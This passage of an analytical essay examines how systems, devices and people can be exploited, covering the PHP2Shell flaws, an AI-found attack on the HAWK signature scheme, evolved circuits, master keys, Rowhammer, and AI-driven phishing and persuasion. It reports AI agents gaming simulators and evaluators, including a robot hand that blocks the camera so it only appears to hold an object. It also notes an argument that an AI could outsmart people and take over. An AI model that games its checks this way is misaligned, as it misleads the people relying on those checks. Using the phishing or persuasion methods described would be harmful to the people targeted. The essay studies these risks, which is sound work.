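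*Highly optimized tolerance*, by the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle, gives a more general reason to expect such a gap. They studied systems that evolution or engineers have tuned to perform well in uncertain conditions. One of their models resembles a forest on a grid, where sparks land more often in some places than in others, and a spark that hits a tree burns it and every tree connected to it. A designer who wants to keep as many trees as possible cuts firebreaks mainly where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken stands where they are rare. Most fires stay small, but an occasional spark in one of those stands burns a huge area.

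A second paper, *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), describes such systems as robust to the uncertainties their designers planned for, but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. Even a small amount of design produced this pattern in the model. In *Complexity and robustness*, Carlson and Doyle (2002) claim that being "robust yet fragile" is one of the most important features of complex systems, and not an accident of how they evolved.

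An arsonist who has a map of the forest will start the fire in a stand of trees with no firebreaks. The forest's record of small fires can't be used to predict how far that fire will spread, because the recorded fires came from sparks that landed where the designer expected them. A designer who expects arsonists can cut firebreaks everywhere, but this leaves fewer trees.

Still, attacks face obstacles that accidents don't. Cook notes that it is hard to foresee how small flaws might combine into an accident, and attackers have to foresee such combinations to exploit them. Unlike a storm, attackers also usually have to stay hidden, and they may give up if they expect punishment.

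Some preparations also work regardless of the cause. A hospital generator supplies power whether a storm or a saboteur brought down the lines, unless the saboteur also disabled the generator. Accident research is therefore a decent guide to how well people recover, but a poor guide to how likely several safeguards are to fail together.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell. Either could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. In one, PHP enters one of Dullien's weird states when it runs out of memory partway through preparing the data for a request and its clean-up code then treats the unfinished data as valid.

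Researchers at the security company Wiz said in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that the underlying flaws were decades old. Turning them into an exploit took a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could manage, but AI models have made it much easier.

The details were meant to stay secret until the fixes were ready, but on 20 October Calif, the firm that had found the flaws, accidentally published a video of its attack. According to the timeline in Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, tools named after the flaws were scanning the internet more than nine hours before the fixes came out. About a third of the requests from such tools were labelled as defensive by their senders, which made it harder to pick out the attackers. Someone had known about the flaws even before the video, because Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit them on a decoy server on 17 October, as reported in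 TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026).

Many organisations shut their websites without waiting for an attack. The Straits Times' *Governments, companies take websites offline over PHP flaws* lists closures of German federal sites, some BBC web portals, and the sites of the Port of Rotterdam, numerous Dutch hospitals and Japan's tax agency. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took down some of its systems, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own advice. Germany and Finland said they knew of no successful attack on their sites.

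By 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, but SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of widespread exploitation. Attacks had worked 35 times on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy to attack. About three weeks after the fixes, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

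Quick patching can't be the whole explanation. Nearly a week after the release, 32.5 million PHP services still showed vulnerable version numbers and only 11.2 million showed fixed ones, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Some had probably received a fix without a change in version number, but many millions must have remained open to attack.

Friction probably gave more protection. An attacker needs to know how the target arranges its memory, which varies from server to server, and an expert quoted by ITPro says this is hard to find out remotely without crashing the process. In the step model, p was low, and failures left traces that anyone looking could find.

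This friction may not last. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, found that leading AI models could adapt the exploit to a new target in hours. The open models it tested could not, but Hacktron expects that gap to narrow.

Attackers can also exploit the common-cause problem by choosing targets that resemble one another. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 23 October and concentrated on firewalls from one manufacturer, Palo Alto Networks. The attackers went from first connection to lasting control in less than 15 minutes. Because many customers own similar firewalls, an exploit tuned to one was more likely to work on the next.

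A low count of confirmed break-ins also doesn't prove that there were few. One variant of the attack reads passwords and keys from a server's memory and sends them back inside a cookie, leaving no malicious program to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* warns that thieves often use stolen credentials weeks later, and that installing the fix doesn't recover them.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, also had very little slack. It had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. People had found the underlying memory problem in 2024, but work on it kept stalling.

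In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The shutdowns look reasonable given what people knew on 21 October. Belgium's foreign ministry closed its websites after reports of attacks, although the country's cybersecurity centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites. But if credible reports reliably make governments close their own websites, that is also a regularity that someone could exploit, since the reports alone would be enough to get the websites closed.

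### A cheap response: HAWK

People can respond to a flaw much more easily when nothing yet depends on the flawed part. HAWK was a method for signing digital messages, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University, had entered it in a US government competition to choose new standards.

On 28 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had worked out largely by itself. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small version that exists for researchers to attack, the expected effort fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and recovering a key now takes under four hours on a large server. The versions meant for real use were still impractical to attack,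 but their safety margin was much smaller than before.

The designers soon withdrew HAWK. They could have repaired it by doubling the size of its keys, as Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* explains, but it would then have been less efficient than its rivals. No website had to close, and eight other candidates remained in that round of the competition.

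The review exists to find such failures. One earlier candidate was broken on an ordinary laptop in about an hour, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). But the response also depended on the discoverer disclosing the weakness publicly. A hostile discoverer could have kept it secret and hoped that HAWK would become a standard.

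### The cost of hurrying

Colorado's app for digital IDs and state services, which has 2.1 million users, was still offline in late November 2026 after an attack that probably exposed data on nearly 150,000 people, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network also took some systems offline that month while it investigated unauthorised access to them. Hackaday saw no sign that November's outages were a coordinated attack, and suggested that they might be a new normal of AI-developed exploits, attack frameworks and "fragile patches".

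The remark about patches is only a suggestion, but hurried patching could cause some of the damage an attacker wants. A patch changes a running system, and people who install it without proper testing may break something the flaw didn't affect.

Waiting to patch is also dangerous. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites industry reports in which the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025. Over the period covered by the latest report, the median time organisations took to finish patching rose from 32 days to 43.

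Some AI-driven intrusions in 2026 moved faster than people could respond. Defenders can keep up by installing patches and shutting down systems automatically, and one expert in ITPro recommends automating patches. But automatic responses are more predictable than human ones, so an attacker can learn what triggers them.

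## Physical devices and the laws of nature

Premise 2 is most plausible when applied to matter. The laws of nature have no purpose that a falling stone could defeat. If the stone does something that a physicist's equation rules out, the equation is wrong. Simulators are different because they are meant to imitate real physics, and programmers make mistakes when writing them. An AI that learns by trial and error inside a simulator often finds these mistakes.

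### Errors in simulated physics

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems surprising the people who built them. In one, researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with boxes, ramps and movable walls. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. The yard had no edges at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. After the researchers enclosed the yard, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

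In another case, the simulator was a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. Researchers trained a player inside the imitation, where it had to survive monsters' fireballs. The player found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing and sometimes made a half-formed fireball disappear. It was exploiting errors in the imitation, so the trick would have failed in the real game.

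A third case is less clear. Researchers wanted a simulated humanoid to find as many ways of moving forward as possible, including some in which each foot spent very little time on the ground. They assumed it could not move forward without its feet touching the ground at all. When they removed a rule that ended the trial if the body fell over, the humanoid dropped to the floor and slid on its hips with its feet in the air. Dharna and colleagues list this among exploits of the environment, but a real robot might be able to do something similar. The researchers were wrong about what a body can do, and people make that kind of mistake about real objects too.

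Simulators still contain many errors. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, describes a project in which an AI agent tried to break 25 newly built simulations using only moves the robot was allowed to make. The agent found a real defect in about three quarters of them.

The objector can point out that no real ramp passes through a wall when someone pushes it at the right angle. Behaviour tuned to a simulator often fails outside it. In another project in the survey, an AI wrote a reward for walking and tested it only in simulation. When researchers tried the result on a real four-legged robot, the robot's forward speed was zero. A long list of simulator exploits is therefore weak evidence about nature.

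But people mostly rely on nature through devices such as chips, locks and engines, and their idea of what each device does leaves out most of its physics. A device can therefore depart from its intended machine, in Dullien's sense, without breaking any law of nature.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran the best-known search for unusual behaviour in a real device. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells that software can reconnect. Its designers meant the cells to handle only 0s and 1s. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits, and looked for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Ideally, the output would stay at five volts for one tone and zero for the other.

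This would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within five billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes about a ten-thousandth of a second per cycle. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search worked like breeding:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
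3. It scored each circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
4. It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings, with a preference for high scorers.
5. It repeated the process from the second step for 5,000 generations.

No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks and tested about 250,000 of roughly 10⁵⁴² possible circuits.

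Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and a few of those had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these unconnected cells constant made the circuit work much worse. The unconnected cells were probably affecting their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields, which the chip's digital description leaves out. The working circuit wasn't really digital, because designers push the transistors in logic cells towards 0 or 1, and the search had used the transistors' behaviour in between.

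The circuit depended on its surroundings. During the search, the chip stayed within five degrees of about 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 43°C, with a light bulb beside the chip, its output flickered for one of the tones. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, it flickered for the other. When Thompson moved the circuit to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

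He did not try a second chip, but he expected trouble because no two chips are exactly alike. He proposed scoring every circuit on about ten chips held at different temperatures, so that a circuit could succeed only by using properties the chips all shared. An attacker who wanted an exploit to work on many devices could do the same.

### An oscillator that was really a radio

Bird and Layzell describe a similar search that went wrong in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. He wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, without the capacitor that engineers normally use to set the frequency.

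The computer sampled each circuit's output 20 times over two thousandths of a second. If the average frequency f was above 60 Hz, the score was

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the signal, k is a constant, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies sampled, and f_target is 25 kHz. A circuit scored well if its signal was strong, steady and close to the target. Otherwise it scored only a. Layzell had included a because transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so the search needed something to reward at the start.

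Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating properly. They picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and the signals were steady enough to pass for oscillation during the brief test. The printed tracks on the board served as an aerial. Layzell had not designed a receiver or given the search any information about radio waves.

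These circuits would presumably have done badly in a room without computers. The genuine oscillators were fragile too. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but worked again after the computer reloaded them. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because it gave them a path to ground.

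Bird and Layzell also report that a simulation of the oscillators failed to oscillate, even when it included all the stray capacitance they expected to find in the board. Neither the board's designer nor an attacker could have predicted these circuits from such a simulation, so someone had to find them by testing circuits on the board itself.

Both experiments count against the strong version of the objection. In each, a fairly crude search found physical effects outside the device's intended use. The experiments are weaker evidence about attacks, because each search had complete control of its device, a score within seconds and no opposition. An attacker trying to misuse someone else's equipment usually has none of these advantages.

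Thompson had failed in earlier attempts that checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold. The search needed a score that rose slightly when a circuit improved slightly. Targets that give only a yes or no are much harder to search, unless the attacker finds a way to get partial answers.

### Master keys and memory chips

In an office building, each door typically has its own key, and a master key opens all of them. Each pin in a door's lock independently accepts either the height cut into the ordinary key or the height cut into the master, so any mixture of the two keys also opens the lock. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found that this lets someone work out the master key one cut at a time. Gwern's *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* compares this to guessing a badly designed password one letter at a time.

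Suppose the lock has six pins and each can have seven heights, so there are 7⁶, or 117,649, possible keys. An employee with an ordinary key can copy it except at the first pin, and try the six other heights there. If one of them opens the door, it is the master key's height for that pin. If none does, the master key has the same height there as the ordinary key. Repeating this for every pin takes at most 6 × 6 = 36 attempts and gives the employee a key to the whole building.

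This exploit is much more useful to an attacker than Thompson's circuit would be. It works at any temperature and on any lock of the same basic design. This is because it depends on something the manufacturer carefully reproduces in every copy, whereas Thompson's circuit depended on accidents of one piece of silicon. Similarity between copies also helped the attacker with the firewalls in the PHP attacks.

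Rowhammer is an attack on computer memory, which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in cells packed tightly into rows. If a program reads one row repeatedly and quickly, charge can leak from the rows beside it and flip some of their bits, which may belong to another program or to the operating system. The software's rules forbid a program from changing memory it has no permission to write to, but they don't cover leaking charge. Real attackers can therefore cause bit flips like the one in Dullien's server example, though they can't freely choose which bit flips.

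Security people disagree about how much this matters. Sceptics say the few demonstrations are slow, hard to reproduce, and likely to make the computer difficult to use while they run. They contrast Rowhammer with Meltdown, a processor flaw made public in 2018, whose demonstration read passwords out of another program's memory and forced manufacturers to act. But Dullien and Mark Seaborn had already shown in 2015 that an ordinary program could use Rowhammer to take full control of a Linux computer. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google did the same in less than two minutes on a PC with newer memory chips that had built-in protection.

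The demonstrations show that Rowhammer is fast enough to work. They don't show that criminals would bother with it while stolen passwords are easier to get, and there is little public evidence that criminals use it. Whether they would is a question of effort, so it bears on the weak version of the objection. The strong version doesn't adequately explain how a leaking capacitor can bypass an access permission.

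### Chaos and the game of pinball

Some physical systems are hard to exploit because nobody can predict them for long. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a pinball table with three round posts at the top, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. A ball moves between them without friction, and the player wants it to keep bouncing there for as long as possible.

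Now imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. The post is curved, so the paths meet it at slightly different angles and separate after the bounce. The angle between them is at least 2d / R. By the time they reach the next post, a distance L away, the gap between them is at least

L × 2d / R = (2 × 5 / 2) × d = 5d

Every bounce multiplies the gap by at least five, so an initial gap d grows to at least 5ᴺ × d after N bounces. If the player's aim is off by 0.1 mm, about the width of a hair, the error is over 6 cm after four bounces, and the prediction is useless. If the aim is off by a millionth of that, the width of an atom, the error reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. Making the aim a million times better therefore gains about eight bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents the player from doing much better than that.

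The calculation is correct, but it applies only to a ball that nobody touches after launch. If the player could see and correct the ball's path to within 0.1 mm after every bounce, the error would grow to about 0.5 mm on the way to the next post and then shrink again with the next correction. The player could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely without any long-range prediction.

One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* said that people cope with weather mainly by finding ways to handle whatever comes, and that intelligence is more about steering events than predicting them. Another noted that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer if you know their state well enough, because a tiny push has large effects. Others replied that control lasts only as long as contact with the system, and that an opponent who is also watching and correcting can cancel a small push with much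 less intelligence than it took to plan.

Heninger agrees that good pinball players avoid the problem. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. They stay away from the posts where they can't tell what the ball will do.

The goal in Gwern's *Hacking Pinball High Scores* (2025) is to convince a third party that you got a high score, and the essay lists dozens of ways to do this without predicting the ball's path. Some involve changing the machine, such as steering the ball with magnets or running nylon thread across the table as an invisible barrier. Others don't require you to play, such as bribing the owner to edit the list of high scores, paying a professional to play, or finding a machine whose record-holder has your initials. The essay also suggests playing on an aeroplane in free fall, where the ball would float and the tilt sensor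 would not work.

Nobody has tested most of this list, and some of it is plainly a joke. The argument doesn't depend on tests, because bribing an owner is obviously possible. But Gwern has changed the goal. Heninger's player wanted to keep a ball bouncing between three posts, while most of Gwern's cheats are ways to make somebody believe a number. A scoreboard is an abstraction and can be wrong about the game. There is no scoreboard to edit if the goal is to make a storm hit a particular city in three weeks.

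Heninger has shown a limit on prediction, and Gwern has shown that one goal can be reached without such prediction. The limit still matters to an AI if its plan requires one exact chain of events in a chaotic system that it can't keep correcting. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that such limits exist but argues that they would not stop an AI from outsmarting people and taking over. That seems right, since people have seized power without forecasting the weather, but it leaves open whether the AI would have some other dependable way to succeed.

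### What robots have learned to get away with

Robots offer a more direct test of what AI systems find when they act on real objects. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained it against Robometer, an AI model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has done what it was told. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also opened the wrong drawer, while failing to open the right one, 10.9 points more often.

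They then ran the trained arm's software on a real one, without further training.

| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Rewarded by Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Rewarded by the simulator's own record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer usually gave a low score when the arm failed, because most failures barely moved anything. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored far better. After training, the arm therefore succeeded in some cases where it had previously failed, but in others it opened the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues largely removed the problem by digitally putting the other drawers back in place in the images before scoring them.

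The arm had learned to satisfy a faulty evaluator rather than to exploit a flaw in physics, so the habit survived the move to a real cabinet. A trick that relied on pushing a drawer through a wall would have stopped working there. This suggests that the simulator exploits most relevant to the real world are those that fool the person or system checking the result. Dharna and colleagues give another example, in which a person watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

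Hand-written checks can be just as easy to satisfy. Li and colleagues cite an audit of seven robot benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One check counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin.

None of this shows a robot discovering a shortcut through trial and error on real hardware. Researchers have seldom studied the question. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robots, reports little work on how hard one can train a robot against a learned judge before the score stops reflecting performance on the task. Engineers do appear to expect trouble. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that HIL-SERL, a method for training robots with human help, adds new examples to its success detector to correct the detector's errors.

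### How slow trials limit the search

One reason for the shortage of evidence is that physical trials are slow, and every failure leaves something to clean up. Li and colleagues measured how much this matters in an experiment with simulated robots, where the simulation could be saved and reloaded, unlike a real kitchen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 28% of the tasks when it could see only what the robot's sensors reported and could not start again. It completed 53% when it could return to saved moments without limit. In two thirds of those successes it began from a saved moment, which let it practise the hard part without repeating the rest.

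The same arithmetic as in the step model applies here. Thompson's 250,000 trials took about two weeks because each lasted five seconds. At a minute each they would have taken nearly six months, and at an hour each more than 28 years. Some experiments take longer than an hour. Li and colleagues also describe a simulated greenhouse in which AI agents had a single year and four compartments to find a good way to control the climate. Three inexpensive language models did about as well as a standard grower's settings and worse than a conventional optimisation program. The models had planted in two batches, so their measurements during the season did not affect what they planted.

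An attacker with more equipment can run trials in parallel. A thousand copies of a device would cut those 28 years to about ten days, though buying a thousand of anything unusual is conspicuous. AI systems can also do more of the physical work. In one project in the survey, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a real robot arm and succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks. In another, AI agents improved the training of physical robots, using routines that automatically checked each result and reset the equipment.

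Understanding a device saves far more time than either. Thompson's search used no knowledge of transistors, so it needed a quarter of a million attempts, while Blaze, who understood how a lock works, needed at most a few dozen. Slow trials are therefore a strong defence against blind search but a weaker one against an attacker who can work out what to try, especially if the device is common enough to buy and take apart at home.

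## Whether people can be exploited like machines

Gwern and a commenter on the forum LessWrong disagree about whether people can be exploited like machines. In *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, Gwern describes security guards as "non-computerized ways of implementing rules" such as "if laminated plastic, allow in". A stranger who wears the right piece of plastic and says the right words can walk past them.

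The commenter was answering a post that claimed intelligence agencies could stop people thinking about a subject by having disreputable people champion it. The post called this a "zero-day", the security term for a flaw that attackers know about before defenders have a fix. The commenter replied that people are far more robust than software. A zero-day in an operating system can give an attacker total control of it, while a human zero-day such as junk food might make someone eat 5% more calories a day.

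Another reader thought the 5% showed very little, because most people already live under the sway of a religion, a party or a national identity, and this required no secret access to their brains. The reader added that there is a wide range between what political lobbyists achieve today and total control.

The 5% was only an illustration, and it is probably too low. In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health housed 20 adults for four weeks and let them eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 calories a day more on ultra-processed food than on unprocessed food, around a fifth of an adult's normal intake. The effect is large, but a food company can use it only to make its customers eat more.

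The example of religion has a different weakness. Religions and nations can greatly change what people believe and do, but this takes years, usually starting in childhood, and the help of thousands of willing people. Their leaders also can't make followers believe whatever they like. A bishop who told a congregation to worship someone else would soon lose members.

### Minds, jobs and three kinds of hacking

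Ginis and Klein, in an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, argue that human minds need organised protection much as software does. They concede a limit to the comparison, which is premise 2 applied to the mind. Software has an intended function and human cognition doesn't, so it is hard to say where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins.

The objection is less true of people at work. A guard's job has a specification, which is to admit people who have permission and keep out everyone else. Checking for a badge is a shortcut, so a stranger with a forged badge can get in even though the specification forbids it. A voter making up their mind has no such specification, but may still respond to some messages in dependable ways, and a manipulator can exploit that regularity without a specification.

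In *Hacking humans*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017) noted that people use the phrase "AI hacking a human" for three different things. The AI might get someone to take a particular action, change the person's values, or overwhelm their independence and turn them into a mere instrument. The evidence is good for the first and thin for the third. For the second, there is moderate evidence for changes in opinion, which are milder than changes in values.

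### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot's directions in what looked like a fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then closed the door and filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by, and all 26 followed its directions.

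Schneier retells this experiment in *The Coming AI Hackers* as though all 26 participants had watched the robot fail, when only 13 had. It is still striking that all 13 followed it, but if a fifth of people would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about one time in 18.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) also describes variations on the experiment, with 42 volunteers in all. The researchers told some volunteers that the robot had broken down. The robot pointed others to a dark room blocked by furniture. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and some followed it even then.

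The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so the response depends heavily on the setting. It also depends on what the robot tells them. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated building in which a robot sent people one way while a crowd went another. More people followed the robot when it explained its directions.

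Volunteers in a university study may reasonably assume that nobody will let them get hurt, so the experiment probably overstates how willing people would be to follow a faulty robot in a real fire. Obedience also isn't always a mistake. People often stay put when an alarm sounds or head for a familiar door when a closer one is available, and a guide they readily obey could save their lives.

### Phishing

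Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient, which used to take too much work to do on a large scale.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails from an AI system that researched each person online and wrote to them individually, and 56% when the same system had some human help.

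The trial shows that a well-aimed email works far better than an ordinary one. It doesn't show that AI matches human experts, because each group had only about 25 people and one extra click would change a group's result by four percentage points. The experts also sent the same email to their whole group, so they were not trying to do what the AI did.

A much larger trial gave lower numbers. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. The university had told staff to expect a phishing exercise and to delete anything suspicious.

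| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 99 | 24% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4% |

The warning probably explains part of the gap between this 10% and the earlier 54%. The AI models were also small enough for an attacker to run privately and much weaker than the best available, so a determined attacker in 2026 could probably exceed 10%.

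The researcher who beat the AI spent seven minutes on each target, while the AI took about 45 seconds and cost three cents per target. At a 10% click rate, an attacker using the AI needs to reach 44 people for a 99% chance of at least one click, which costs $1.32. At a 24% click rate, the researcher needs to reach only 17 people for the same chance, but has to work for two hours.

Unexpectedly, the employees with the most information about themselves online clicked least. The AI tended to write something vague when it had a lot of material to paraphrase, and a short, pointed email when it had only a few facts. Collecting more data about someone doesn't automatically give an attacker more influence over them.

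Both trials measured clicks, which don't always lead to a break-in. A login that also requires a code from the user's phone can make a stolen password useless. Filters might help too, but the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. Heiding and colleagues got better results with an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, their test included only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flags one legitimate email in 20 would raise no false alarms on 18 about 40% of the time.

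### Effort as evidence

Stage magic suggests why it matters if tailoring takes little effort. Gwern quotes the magician Teller's advice to make the secret "a lot more trouble than the trick seems worth". To pull 500 live cockroaches out of a top hat on television, Teller and his partner hired an entomologist, built a hidden compartment from a material that cockroaches can't cling to, and practised for weeks. Audiences fall for such tricks because they don't imagine anyone would go to so much trouble.

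People judge messages in a similar way. An email that mentions your current project and a colleague's name used to be some evidence that it was genuine, because few swindlers would spend an afternoon on you. It is much weaker evidence now that such an email costs three cents. People's habits of suspicion were sensible when deception was more expensive, but those habits now fail, which makes future fraud hard to predict from past rates. People may form new habits, but probably only after many of them have lost money.

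### Changing what people think

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of persuasion experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

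The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by about 12 points, compared with 9 to 11 for other leading models of the time. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion about 40% more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

These are large effects for nine minutes of conversation about politics. They are averages, though, so everyone may have moved a little or a few people may have moved a lot. The participants were also paid to take part, whereas most people can leave a conversation when they want to.

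The researchers gave the models eight strategies for persuading people, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appealing to moral values worked less well than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving a model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

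The models mostly persuaded people by giving them reasons, which is how a person is supposed to change their mind, so this doesn't resemble sending a malformed request to a server. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An attacker who supplies false evidence leaves the listener's reasoning intact and corrupts its input, much as a valid request can carry false data. Checking the evidence takes time that someone in the middle of a conversation rarely has.

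The experiments also included a search for more persuasive replies. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for the leading ones. These small gains are at most limited evidence that minds lack easily found weak spots, because choosing among a dozen sensible replies is a very shallow search and is unlikely to turn up anything strange.

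Other studies broadly find real effects too, but their size varies with the subject. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates in real elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around ten points. American voters presumably moved less because they had firmer views of two very familiar candidates.

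Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those details it did about as well as a person. This seems to conflict with the British experiments, in which personal information helped very little. Those experiments had a far larger sample and deserve more weight on that point. Tailoring may matter more in phishing because the recipient has to believe a message is part of their normal work before reading further.

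Some effects last longer than a month. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and it had not recovered two months later. Ginis and Klein point out that the same systems can persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the influence extends beyond questionnaire answers.

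Readers asked Armstrong whether any of this differs from what a charismatic person does. He answered that people regard a quiet, rational chat as harmless and sleep deprivation with endless repetition as brainwashing, partly because the chat has limited power. But he thought an AI might get the results of brainwashing through chat alone. As a test, he proposed asking whether an AI can convince anyone of any belief under certain conditions. If it can, those conditions don't constrain it, and the conversations are unlikely to lead people to the truth.

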